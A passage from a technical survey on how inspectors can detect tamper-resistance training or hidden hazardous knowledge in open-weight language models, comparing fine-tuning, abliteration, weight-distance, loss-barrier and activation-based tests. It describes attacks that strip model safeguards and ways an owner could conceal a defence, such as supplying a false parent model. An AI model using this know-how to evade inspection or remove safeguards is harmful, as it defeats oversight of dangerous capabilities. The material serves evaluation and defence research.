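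The paper concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for this, which may be slightly too strong. On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model reached 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model before rewriting. With three runs each and a spread of two to five points, filtering could still have a modest effect.

The same paper contains a small experiment that is closer to the inspector's problem. The team trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task and then scrubbed the ability from its weights. The scrubbed model took 252 steps on average to relearn the task, while a comparison model that had never trained on it took 75, so removing a capability can make a model slower to learn it than if it had never had it. But when the team rewrote one scrubbed model's weights in the same way as before, leaving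 its function unchanged, its relearning time fell from 280 steps to 25, a third of the comparison model's time. The comparison model was also worse at the task that scrubbing was meant to preserve, so the two were not perfectly matched.

### Making the surface steeper

An inspector can also vary the stretch that Rosati and colleagues applied, which was tenfold on 20 layers. The stretch sped up fine-tuning for the undefended model as well as the defended ones, so the inspector should divide the submitted model's speed-up by that of a control model.

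The model with representation noising sped up by a factor of at least 19 and the undefended model by a factor of five, so the ratio between them is at least 3.8. RMU sped up by a factor of at least 22, which gives a ratio of more than four, but it had already reached 57.3% without the stretch, so the threshold inflates this result. The ratio for NPO is at least 1.4. GradDiff went from more than 510 steps to 196, a speed-up of at least 2.6 times. That minimum is below the undefended model's speed-up, but the actual figure might have been much larger if the team had let the first run continue.

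These factors are lower limits, so they can't show that a defended model responded normally. They also come from very few runs, and NPO-SAM, a variant of NPO, averaged 70 steps after the stretch with a standard deviation of 43. The stretch helped several models about as much as a fivefold increase in the learning rate did, so an inspector who observes both should not count them as independent evidence.

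The comparison has no data-filtered model, which is the most important gap for an inspector. The filtered model learned much faster at a higher learning rate, and a steeper surface might help it for the same reason. If so, a speed-up larger than the undefended control's would only confirm what the inspector already knew, that the model learns slowly at low learning rates.

### Changing the optimiser

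Optimisers respond differently to curvature, so how a model ranks against a control may depend on the optimiser. The table gives the average number of steps to pass 60% in the optimiser tests by Rosati and colleagues, for selected models and rates.

| Model | AdamW, 0.000001 | AdaHessian, 0.000001 | Sophia, 0.000005 | Muon, 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 146 | 26 | 190 |
| Representation noising | More than 510 | 65 | 40 | 410 |
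| RMU | More than 510 | 183 | 46 | 58% after 633 |
| NPO | More than 510 | 467 | 60 | 55% after 765 |
| TAR | More than 510 | Collapsed in every run | 86 | 29%; at least one run collapsed |

Learning rates are not comparable across optimisers, so only comparisons within a column are safe. The model with representation noising was at least five times slower than the undefended one with AdamW, but more than twice as fast with AdaHessian. A flat region of the loss landscape would explain this reversal better than lack of knowledge alone, since AdaHessian takes longer steps where curvature is low. Lack of knowledge would not obviously cause the reversal, because the model has the same facts to learn with either optimiser.

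TAR stands out because every run with AdaHessian collapsed at all three learning rates the team tried. Its average score never exceeded 28%, while the undefended model passed 60% at each rate. Yet TAR reached 62% in 86 steps with Sophia, so it doesn't collapse with every optimiser that estimates curvature. Long steps on a very flat loss surface could well overshoot, which might explain the collapse, but the team did not isolate the cause, and poor AdaHessian settings could also be responsible.

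The NPO model was the least distinctive. It was slower to fine-tune than the undefended model with every optimiser, and its runs with AdaHessian varied widely, averaging 467 steps with a standard deviation of 420. An inspector could easily mistake it for a model that simply has a lot to learn.

The data-filtered model again weakens the test. Rosati and colleagues report that optimisers which use curvature also overcame its resistance easily, but they left out the figures because it had a different base model. Testing whether a change of ranking distinguishes tamper-resistance training from data filtering would require comparing the filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart under each optimiser. If filtering alone can produce the same change, the result for representation noising is much weaker evidence of tamper-resistance training.

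One change in the training settings did separate the filtered model from most of the defended models. With the usual training, the filtered model could not learn hazardous biology at a learning rate of 0.00001. Averaging the gradients of ten batches of 16 examples before each update took the filtered model past 60% in around 200 steps. Averaging over ten batches or using batches of 64 did not materially weaken the defenses of most defended models.

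Averaging ten times as many examples reduces the random variation in the gradient by a factor of about 3.2 and leaves the systematic part unchanged. So the filtered model may have had a large enough gradient to learn from, as expected for data filtering, but one obscured by noise. A model on a plateau would have little gradient to recover. However, the result comes from one filtered model at one learning rate, and each averaged update also used more data, which may account for part of the gain. The test takes little enough compute that an inspector could try it anyway, ideally with the same total number of examples in both conditions.

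### The shape of the learning curve

Two models can reach the same loss after the same number of steps by different routes, so an inspector who looks only at the end of each run would miss the difference. Suppose one model's remaining loss gap halves every 100 steps, leaving an eighth of the gap after 300 steps. A second model stays on a plateau for 150 steps, after which its gap halves every 50 steps, so it also has an eighth left after 300. At step 150, however, the first model has closed about 65% of the gap and the second has closed none of it.

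On a logarithmic scale, the first model's gap falls in a straight line from the start, while the second model's gap stays level and then drops steeply. The inspector can measure how long this plateau lasts and check how its length changes with the learning rate. If the weights have to move a fixed distance in a steady direction to leave the plateau, doubling the learning rate should halve its length. If they wander at random, doubling the rate should cut it to about a quarter.

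Exam scores are a poor measure of this, because the probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise for a long time before that answer becomes its first choice. The inspector should instead record the loss on held-out text on the same subject. Using held-out text also prevents memorised training examples from hiding a plateau.

The published final scores suggest that the total amount learned is not enough to identify a defended model. In 510 steps at a learning rate that was too low, TAR gained 1.7 percentage points, the data-filtered model gained 6.8 and the model with representation noising gained 14.3, which puts the filtered model between two defended ones. Its progress during fine-tuning might still differ from theirs. The defended models can start where gradients are larger and reach a region of small gradients later, while a model that simply lacks the knowledge has no particular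 reason to stop improving and then start again.

An ignorant model could also show a delay, because it may have to learn the basic concepts of a subject before its loss on specialised questions starts to fall. The inspector can check for this by also measuring the loss on introductory material. An ignorant model should improve there during the delay, while a model on a plateau that covers the whole subject should improve on neither the introductory material nor the specialised questions.

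### Gentle training and forceful training

Weaker fine-tuning may be more useful for detecting resistance, although inspectors usually want the strongest they can manage because they are looking for an upper bound. Hossain and colleagues compared weaker and stronger fine-tuning on models with two defences, each with its default settings and with adjusted ones. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and convincing answers, and counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%.

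The weaker attack used at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster to withstand it reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack raised the score of every defended model in the comparison to at least 0.82, whatever the defence's settings, so the large difference seen under the weaker attack almost disappeared. An inspector who ran only the full-strength attack would have learned what the model could do, but would have had no reason to suspect a defence.

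The improvement was smaller in other cases. Adjusted settings reduced the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for a version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team had fitted the settings to this weak attack, so an inspector using a different dataset or learning rate should expect a smaller reduction. Because the benchmark measures refusals and leaves out data-filtered models, it can't show whether a weak attack distinguishes a model that resists fine-tuning from one that lacks the relevant knowledge.

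The effect of tamper-resistance training depends heavily on the base model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR with its default settings to three models, the average score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not fall on the other two. Ordinary training can change the score more than that. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after its developers' standard post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, compared with 0.84 before it. In the Llama 3 family, post-training tended to raise the score. An inspector who compared a submitted model with a control at a different stage of training could therefore mistake an ordinary difference for a trace of tamper-resistance training, or miss a real trace.

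Among malicious attacks that change the weights, the type of attack made a fairly small difference. Averaged over models, the strongest reached 0.84 and the weakest 0.76. The inspector probably gains more from varying the strength of one kind of fine-tuning than from running many kinds at full strength.

### Comparing fine-tuning with methods that use no gradients

A defence that flattens the loss surface should hinder only methods that follow the surface's slope. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested defended models with *abliteration*, which estimates the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. Abliteration involves no training, so a flat surface can't slow it down.

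They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted harmful answers on a standard set of prompts. The rate rose from 13% to 85% for the undefended model, from 2% to 73% for SEAM, the self-destructive model of Wang, Zhu and Wang, and from 5% to only 26% for TAR. TAR resisted a method it was not trained against, which suggests that it does more than make the loss surface unfavourable. These rates count the attack as successful on a prompt if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version, which the team chose in advance using other prompts, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

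TAR's resistance again varied between base models. After abliteration, TAR-defended models with one to two billion weights gave harmful answers to 16% of prompts for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma. An inspector therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one architecture will produce the same response in another.

In a separate test, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on a mixture that was one-tenth harmful. TAR reduced the rate of harmful answers from 76.6% to 50.4%. With their own defence, which trains a model to withstand abliteration, the rate was 76.8%. That defence lowered the success of abliteration from 99% to 65%, so a model can be much harder to abliterate and still respond to fine-tuning as if it had no defence.

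An inspector also needs a control before treating a difference between abliteration and fine-tuning as a trace of a defense. For refusals, fine-tuning can bring out less than a simple edit even in an undefended model, although it should normally bring out at least as much. On the undefended model, abliteration produced harmful answers to 99% of prompts and fine-tuning to 76.6%, though abliteration had an advantage because the team could try many versions of the edit on each prompt.

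The comparison would be more useful for testing knowledge than for testing refusals. An edit that only removes a direction from the weights cannot teach a model biology. If a model scored far higher on hazardous biology after such an edit than after extensive fine-tuning, the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and a lack of knowledge could not explain why the model learned slowly. Kuo and colleagues measured whether models would answer harmful requests, not how much they knew, so their results don't show how often an inspector would get a result this clear. If the edit fails to raise the score, the inspector learns little, because the weights could still contain the knowledge in a form that the edit does not reach.

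## What does comparison with the parent model reveal?

An inspector who has the parent model should give it the same exam as the submitted one. For the TAR model from the first section, the parent's score of 70% would show that the owner had started from a model that could answer questions on the subject. The inspector should therefore not report a low score as the limit of the submitted model's ability.

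The weights become more important when the parent also does badly. Gradient sealing, for example, can stop a model from learning something its parent never knew. The inspector can then fine-tune both models in the same way. If the parent learns much faster, something the owner changed slowed the submitted model's learning. Comparing the weights takes far less compute than fine-tuning and might show where that change is. So far, researchers have mostly compared unlearned models with their parents, to predict how much of a lost capability a model would regain through relearning.

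### Distance and loss barriers

The *weight distance* between two models is the length of the difference between their weights:

distance = ‖θ_submitted − θ_parent‖

If one weight changes by 3, another by 4 and the rest stay the same, the distance from the parent model is 5. Changing every weight by 0.0001 gives a distance of about 0.3 in a model with 11 million weights and about 9 in one with eight billion, so distances are comparable only between versions of the same model.

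An inspector can also test the models that lie between the two. *Linear interpolation* blends their weights in a chosen proportion α:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_parent + α θ_submitted

At α = 0 this is the parent, at α = 1 the submitted model, and at α = 0.5 the average of the two. A *loss barrier* is a rise in loss along this line, and its height is

max over α of [ *L*(θ(α)) − (1 − α) *L*(θ_parent) − α *L*(θ_submitted) ]

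The last two terms subtract a straight line between the losses of the two original models. If the loss on hazardous text climbs steadily from 2 for the parent to 7 for the submitted model, the barrier is zero. Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if the barrier between them is close to zero, so their blends work about as well as the two originals would suggest.

The two-weight model from earlier, *f*(*x*) = *abx*, has a loss of ½(*ab* − 1)². Suppose the parent has *a* = *b* = 1 and the submitted model has *a* = *b* = −1. Both models have zero loss, but at the midpoint, *a* = *b* = 0 and the loss is 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5. The distance between the models is about 2.8.

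Suppose instead that the submitted model has *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01. It still gives the same outputs as the parent, but the distance is about 99. Halfway along the line, *ab* is about 25.5 and the loss is about 300. A large distance or a high barrier can therefore come from rearranging the weights without changing the model's outputs.

### Do models that moved further resist relearning?

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that both measures help predict resistance to relearning. They tested only image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. They tried to make the model forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, and chose the least typical ones because a classifier often fails to recognise such pictures unless it has trained on them. For comparison, they trained another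 model from scratch without the 500 pictures, and it recognised just under half of them.

The team applied a dozen unlearning methods and then briefly fine-tuned each model on the training images, excluding those it was meant to forget. Several methods had lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to around 50%, but fine-tuning brought it back to nearly 100%. The model trained from scratch stayed at about 50%.

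The models that recovered most easily had moved only a short distance from the original, and the most resistant ones had moved furthest. One of the most resistant methods is crude. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, which alone moves the model a distance of about 66, and then repairs the damage by training on the remaining images. In one experiment, accuracy on the forgotten images was 45.8% after this method was applied and 58.6% after relearning.

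Loss barriers were a less reliable guide. There was no barrier between the original model and the one unlearned with SCRUB, which recovered easily, while some moderately resistant models did have a barrier. The team also designed an unlearning method that deliberately raises the loss halfway between the two models. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights only a fairly small distance. On CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved the weights further, but on the harder CIFAR-100 it was quite resistant.

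For an inspector, the model trained from scratch is the most important comparison, because it corresponds to a data-filtered model. It also had a barrier, even though it started from the same initial weights as the original. A barrier therefore can't show that an owner trained a model to resist fine-tuning, since retraining from scratch without the filtered data can also produce one.

Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR on top of three unlearning methods, and it added no resistance to any of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about TAR itself. It is still unknown whether a successful version of TAR would move a model unusually far. Distance also depends on settings that may not transfer to other models. When the team reused their ResNet-18 settings on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights, the method that directly maximises distance no longer gave much protection.

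### Which weights moved?

Distance did much worse on language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied five unlearning methods to two Llama-3.2 models, with one and three billion weights. The models had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of a set of facts about invented authors, which made 30 unlearned models. They then fine-tuned each model on both the forgotten facts and the ones it was supposed to keep.

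The measure of recovery was how much of an answer a model could complete word for word. If a model needs the first three of ten tokens before it produces the rest exactly, it scores 0.7. The rank correlation between distance and the rise in this score was −0.36. A correlation of −1 would mean that models that had moved further always recovered less.

A model further from its parent is not always more resistant to relearning. When the smaller Llama model was trained to forget 10% of the facts, RMU moved it further from the original than GradDiff did (1.26 versus 0.77), but the RMU model's score also rose more after relearning (0.64 versus 0.43). A reference model trained without those facts was 3.26 from the original and had nothing to recover.

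Random damage misleads in the same way. Chen and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved it a distance of 404 from the original, compared with 443 for their own unlearning method. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of questions on hazardous cybersecurity correctly, down from 58.3%. Fine-tuning on harmless data then lowered its score slightly. An inspector who looked only at the distance and the lack of recovery would have called the model tamper-resistant, even though it had never lost the knowledge.

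The team therefore proposed a score, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), that depends on which weights moved. It needs the parent, the submitted model, and samples of target and harmless text. The inspector runs both samples through the parent and records how active each input channel is. For the weight *W*ᵢⱼ, which connects input channel *j* to output *i*, let *t*ⱼ be the channel's activity on target text and *h*ⱼ its activity on harmless text. The weight's importance to each is

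*T*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *t*ⱼ / *h*ⱼ

*H*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *h*ⱼ / *t*ⱼ

with a tiny constant in each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If *D* contains the square of every weight's change, then

FRAG = cos(*T*, *D*) − cos(*H*, *D*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The score is high when the largest changes are in weights that are important for the target text and unimportant for the rest.

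Suppose two weights both have size 1. The first weight's channel has an activity of 4 on target text and 1 on harmless text, and the second's has 1 and 4. The importances of the first and second weights are then 4 and 0.25 for target text, and 0.25 and 4 for harmless text. Changing only the first weight by 1 gives a score of about 0.94 and a distance of 1. Changing both by 1 lowers the score to zero but raises the distance to 1.4.

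The score could plausibly predict resistance because a weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input channel. Fine-tuning on harmless text can therefore barely change a weight whose channel is inactive on that text, so an earlier change to that weight will survive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument weakens when the attacker also has target text, which activates those channels again. This is the case that matters most to inspectors, because they usually fine-tune on target text.

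Even so, when the team fine-tuned on both kinds of text, FRAG's reported correlation with recovery was −0.78. Their own unlearning method follows the same principle as FRAG, which could have inflated the result, so they repeated the calculation without the six models produced by that method. Across the remaining 24 models, the correlation with recovery was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

The −0.74 correlation for FRAG doesn't match the scores the paper lists for individual models. Ranking the 24 models by their listed distances gives −0.10, as reported, but ranking them by FRAG score gives only about −0.27. Rounding has produced some ties in the list, but even breaking them in the most favourable way gives only −0.38. The team may have used a different version of the score to calculate the correlation. Until the difference is explained, it is safer to assume that FRAG's advantage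 over distance is smaller than the published correlations suggest.

Much of that advantage comes from separating two kinds of unlearning. The team's method and another called selective pruning set a small share of the weights to zero. The other three, GradDiff, NPO and RMU, make dense updates, which change most weights slightly. With scores multiplied by 100, as in the paper, selective pruning scored between 0.2 and 1.6, while no dense update scored above 0.016. Among the dense models, the one with the highest score recovered by 0.65, whereas one with a quarter of that score recovered by only 0.07. Chen and colleagues say the score distinguishes only coarsely between dense methods.

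This is a serious limitation for an inspector, because TAR and most other tamper-resistance training probably make dense updates too. None of the five methods in the comparison rehearses attacks or deliberately shapes the loss surface, and fine-tuning eventually overcame all of them. On the smaller model, ten passes of fine-tuning raised the extraction score to between 0.75 and 1.0 for the three methods that the team tested for that long, including its own. A high FRAG score might suggest that relearning will be slow at first, but a low one doesn't rule out tamper-resistance training.

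The team also ran the barrier test and found a barrier of zero for all 42 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or their own method. Only four models, all selectively pruned, had a barrier, with heights between 0.08 and 0.39. The team's own method was the most resistant of the five methods, so in language models the absence of a barrier is not evidence that a model will be easy to retrain.

### Reading the change as a set of directions

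Subtracting the parent's weights can reveal a change that is invisible in the full weights. Suppose a matrix has singular values of up to 15, and the owner adds a change with one nonzero singular value of 0.5. An inspector wouldn't notice it among thousands of larger values in the full matrix, but after subtracting the parent's matrix, it is the only nonzero singular value left.

The method in *Watch the Weights* uses the directions of the change as well as its size. It works as follows:

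1. Subtract the parent's weights from the submitted model's in two matrices per layer, the ones through which the layer's attention and feed-forward parts pass on their results.
2. From each difference, take the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which makes 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the submitted model and record how closely its internal activity lines up with each direction.
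4. Flag any new text that takes this alignment outside the recorded range.

The team tested this method on three published unlearned models. The table shows the share of questions on the unlearned topic that it flagged, before and after the model answered, and the share of questions it mistakenly flagged from MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| What the model had unlearned | Flagged from the question | Flagged by the end of the answer | MMLU questions flagged |
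|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 0.7% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity (RMU) | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content (circuit breakers) | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.9% |

These percentages describe questions put to a model already known to be unlearned. They don't measure the chance of recognising such a model among honest ones, and three models would be far too few to estimate that.

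An inspector can also use the directions to bring back knowledge without fine-tuning. If the model's activity at some point is *a* and a flagged direction of length 1 is *u*, replacing *a* with

*a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*

removes the part along that direction. In the RMU model, this restored 77% of the original performance on hazardous biology and 39% on cybersecurity. As with abliteration, this shows that the knowledge was still in the weights. RMU was also the hardest of the three to detect, which means that weak detection didn't indicate thorough removal. The Harry Potter model was the opposite, easy to detect but the most resistant to this kind of recovery.

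The same technique could in principle reveal hidden knowledge in a defended model, but none of the three models had undergone tamper-resistance training. A defence that works by flattening gradients may not produce a direction that switches knowledge off.

Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves such directions. The team applied the method to three ordinary chat models and used another language model to describe the texts most strongly linked to each direction. About 5% of the directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were related to refusals. An inspector who finds a direction associated with refusing questions about pathogens may therefore be seeing only the effect of normal safety training. The method also reveals only topics that appear in the text the inspector runs through the model.

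### Comparing what happens inside the two models

With both models available, the inspector can run the same text through each and compare their internal activity. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changed activity along those. Relearning often reversed these changes by more than 90%, while changes along directions with less variation were more likely to persist.

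The team explains this with a simplified model in which the share of a change that relearning reverses after *T* steps is roughly

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the variance along the direction in question and *c* is a constant. If relearning reverses 90% of a change in 10 steps along a direction with a variance of 100, it needs 1,000 steps along one with a variance of 1. An inspector could therefore suspect resistance when a submitted model differs from its parent mainly along the minor directions.

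The evidence that this produces resistance is mixed. On questions about hazardous cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6%. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, and relearning brought it back to 54.6%. Steering RMU towards the minor directions hardly helped, since relearning still restored the score to 53.9%. It worked better when combined with a technique that removes the dominant directions from the gradients during unlearning. With the best combination, the model scored 25.9% after unlearning and only 31.6% after relearning, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Where a change falls within the model's activity may therefore matter, but targeting the minor directions isn't enough by itself.

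In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity to tell suppressed knowledge from erased knowledge. One measure, centred kernel alignment, tests whether texts that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. They also compared the models' Fisher information, the average squared gradient, which describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. In Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, a single round of unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% by as much as 21 percentage points, and one pass of relearning usually brought it back to around 77%. The internal activity stayed largely intact throughout. They point out that small changes near a model's output can sharply lower its scores without disturbing the earlier layers.

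If a submitted model's activity on target text closely matches that of a parent that has the hazardous knowledge, an inspector should suspect that the knowledge is still there, even if the model scores low on tests of it. A poor match is harder to interpret, because a large change in activity doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. TAR's random-vector stage, for example, should make activity on hazardous text very different from the parent's, yet that stage alone did little to prevent relearning.

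### When there is no parent to compare

Some of these ideas partly work on a single model. *Watch the Weights* also tested directions taken from a model's full weights instead of their difference from the parent's. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. An inspector with only one model wouldn't know which group it belonged to.

Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, is another way to explore the surroundings of a single set of weights. It made SpecDef models unstable, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which it restored the lost knowledge of unlearned language models. They suggest that unlearning had moved the weights so little that rounding undid the change. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.32, both values round to 0.3. In their own image classifiers, rounding restored no knowledge before the models collapsed.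 The test takes little compute, and a sudden rise in the score would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but no change could simply mean that unlearning had moved the weights too far for rounding to undo.

An inspector can also interpolate between the submitted model and a copy they have successfully fine-tuned. If the loss on target text stays level most of the way and then drops, the submitted weights were probably on a plateau. For a data-filtered model, the loss should start to fall much sooner. This is only a proposal. Once a fine-tuning run has worked, the inspector already knows that the model can learn the subject, but a plateau would still be a reason to distrust failed runs on related subjects.

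An owner who wants to hide a defence has a reason to withhold the parent model. They could also supply a false parent, for example by applying tamper-resistance training, lightly fine-tuning the result on harmless data, and presenting the version from before the fine-tuning as the parent. The distance between the two models would then be small, the barrier would be close to zero, and the main directions of change would relate to the harmless data. Fine-tuning on biology would fail equally on both models.

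Weight distance and loss barriers can expose an owner who carelessly substitutes a false parent model. A loss barrier on harmless text between a model and its supposed parent suggests that the owner trained the two separately or rearranged the weights. But both measures are the same in either direction, so they can't show which model came first. Unless the base model is public, the inspector needs records that the owner could not have altered later, such as copies of the weights that an outside party received during training.

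Those records would have to begin early for a defence like DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi use to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining. They filter medical documents out of the training data, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, take one step that raises the loss on some of the removed documents. Because these steps start at the beginning of pretraining, an inspector who wanted an undefended version would have to train it from scratch. For a model with one billion weights, that would take about 20 billion tokens at the ratio of tokens to weights that Glarou and Jaggi used.

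The team also tried starting the suppression after 20% or 60% of the training. This would leave the owner with an undefended checkpoint, but it would be only partly trained and might have little medical knowledge. Starting later made the models more resistant, but this advantage was smaller in larger models. With 521 million weights, suppression from the start kept about 85% of the resistance that the latest start gave, and did less harm to general knowledge and biology. An owner therefore loses little by defending a model from the first step, so an inspector who asks for the parent may be told, truthfully, that none exists.

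## Does tamper-resistance training harm benign performance or mark ordinary outputs?

An inspector without the parent model or hazardous data can still run the submitted model on standard benchmarks and read its answers to ordinary questions. This would be the simplest way to detect tamper-resistance training if such training always did visible damage.

### The cost in general ability

TAR noticeably harms benign performance. Tamirisa and colleagues measured the harm with MMLU, a general knowledge exam, leaving out subjects related to the topic they were suppressing. They also tested four simpler defences that don't simulate attacks during training. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

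| Suppressed topic | Undefended | Four simpler defences | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 65.0% to 65.8% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 66.8% to 67.6% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 66.1% to 66.8% | 60.7% |

TAR lowered benign performance by 10.6 points on average, while none of the simpler defences lowered it by more than 2.3. The retain loss is supposed to prevent this, but training also has to reduce the tamper-resistance loss, so the result is a compromise. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, with a retain loss of ½*w*² and a tamper-resistance loss of ½(*w* − 1)². If both losses count equally, training ends at *w* = 0.5, where the retain loss is 0.125. If the tamper-resistance loss counts four times as much, training ends at *w* = 0.8, where the retain loss is 0.32.

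The team saw the same trade-off in practice. When they reduced the weight on biosecurity tamper resistance from 4 to 1, the MMLU score rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, and the average hazardous biology score after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. An owner could therefore keep most of the resistance while losing less than half as much MMLU accuracy.

Some of the damage comes from the random-vector stage, which by itself lowered the MMLU score to 59.7%. In the paper's formula, the retain loss then keeps the model's internal activations close to what they were after that stage, which would help preserve the damage. But the pseudocode uses the original model for this comparison, so it isn't clear which version the team ran. The retain data are also limited to biology texts and chat examples, while MMLU covers 57 subjects.

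The version of TAR that protects refusals scored 6.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which rates conversations, compared with 8.1 for the undefended model, even though the team had added 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning to raise its score. Before any tampering, jailbreak prompts worked on it 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

Prompts also exposed a weakness in the first TAR models that Tamirisa and colleagues released. They credit this finding to Qi and colleagues, who published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in 2024. The weakness arose because the retain data mistakenly contained a lot of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress. It disappeared once the team cleaned the data and retrained the models. An inspector should therefore still test a model with prompts even if it resists fine-tuning, because its owner may have made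 a similar mistake.

Hossain and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they tested a released TAR model on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. It scored about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. With 560 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

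Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did even more damage. On Llama models, they reduced MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. That is slightly worse than guessing, so the models were probably failing to give usable answers to some questions. Malicious attacks still raised the models' average harmfulness score to at least 0.70 out of 1. Another defence, CRL, caused no loss on MMLU-Pro but on average gave no protection against malicious attacks. The loss in benign performance is therefore a poor indicator of how well a defence resists tampering.

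The loss of ability also depends on the defence's settings. When Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences on three models each, the loss shrank in five of the six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 14 points to 8. An owner who wanted to hide a defence would therefore have good reason to tune it.

Other methods do little harm to begin with. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON largely preserves general ability and the capacity to learn harmless tasks. Rosati and colleagues found that SpecDef changed benchmark scores by at most about one point, as expected, because its extra layers cancel the stretch. Normal performance therefore doesn't show that a model is undefended.

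### Damage close to the target topic

A normal average can also hide serious damage in a few subjects. If a model loses 20 points in three of MMLU's 57 subjects and nothing in the others, its average falls by about one point. The TAR scores in the table show even less of this damage because they leave out the related subjects, where it is likely to be worst.

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to suppress hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They then tested the models on the neighbouring subjects of virology, college biology and computer security, which the models were supposed to retain. RMU reduced accuracy by 48% on the hazardous questions and 28% on the neighbouring subjects. A variant called Adaptive-RMU reduced it by 54% and 49%. These are relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts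 as 50%.

Without a parent model, an inspector could look for such a dip by using control models to predict each subject score from the others. Suppose the submitted model scores 33% in virology, while control models that match it in chemistry and medicine score between 48% and 55%. With 150 virology questions, the standard error is about four points, so the dip is probably real, but a model trained on filtered data could have the same dip.

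Perplexity on harmless text may distinguish the two better than exam scores do. The next table shows how many times larger perplexity became after unlearning with some of the methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested. Gradient ascent simply raises the loss on the hazardous text.

| Method | Hazardous text | Harmless text from the same fields | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 10⁴ | 10² | 1.0 |
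| Adaptive-RMU | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 1.0 |
| NPO | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 1.1 |
| DPO | 10³¹ | 10²⁸ | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ |

Llama 3 models choose from 128,256 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256, or about 10⁵. The NPO and DPO models had far higher perplexity than that on harmless text from the two fields, but predicted general text about as well as before. The training must have pushed down the probability of the correct tokens, because a model that simply knew nothing about a field could still do as well as uniform guessing.

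The exam scores barely showed the problem. The DPO model lost only 6.6% of its accuracy in the neighbouring subjects, perhaps because a multiple-choice exam mainly tests which of a few answers the model prefers. An inspector should therefore measure the model's loss on ordinary virology papers as well as its score on a virology exam. Measuring the loss requires no hazardous text, and an increase this large would be obvious even without a parent model for comparison.

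However, it would be a trace of heavy-handed unlearning, and none of the 12 methods is tamper-resistance training. TAR should have a smaller effect on perplexity, because it pushes predictions on hazardous text towards equal probabilities, which limits the perplexity to about 10⁵, and because its retain data include harmless biology. Damage of roughly that size can spread to neighbouring subjects, as it did with Adaptive-RMU, but measurements would be needed to tell whether TAR's damage also spreads.

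### Traces in answers and internal activity

The model's answers may also contain a trace of the training. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025; not the team that proposed FRAG) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals. They made two unlearned versions of each of four chat models, one with RMU and one with NPO. RMU moves the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. NPO makes hazardous text less probable than it was under the original model.

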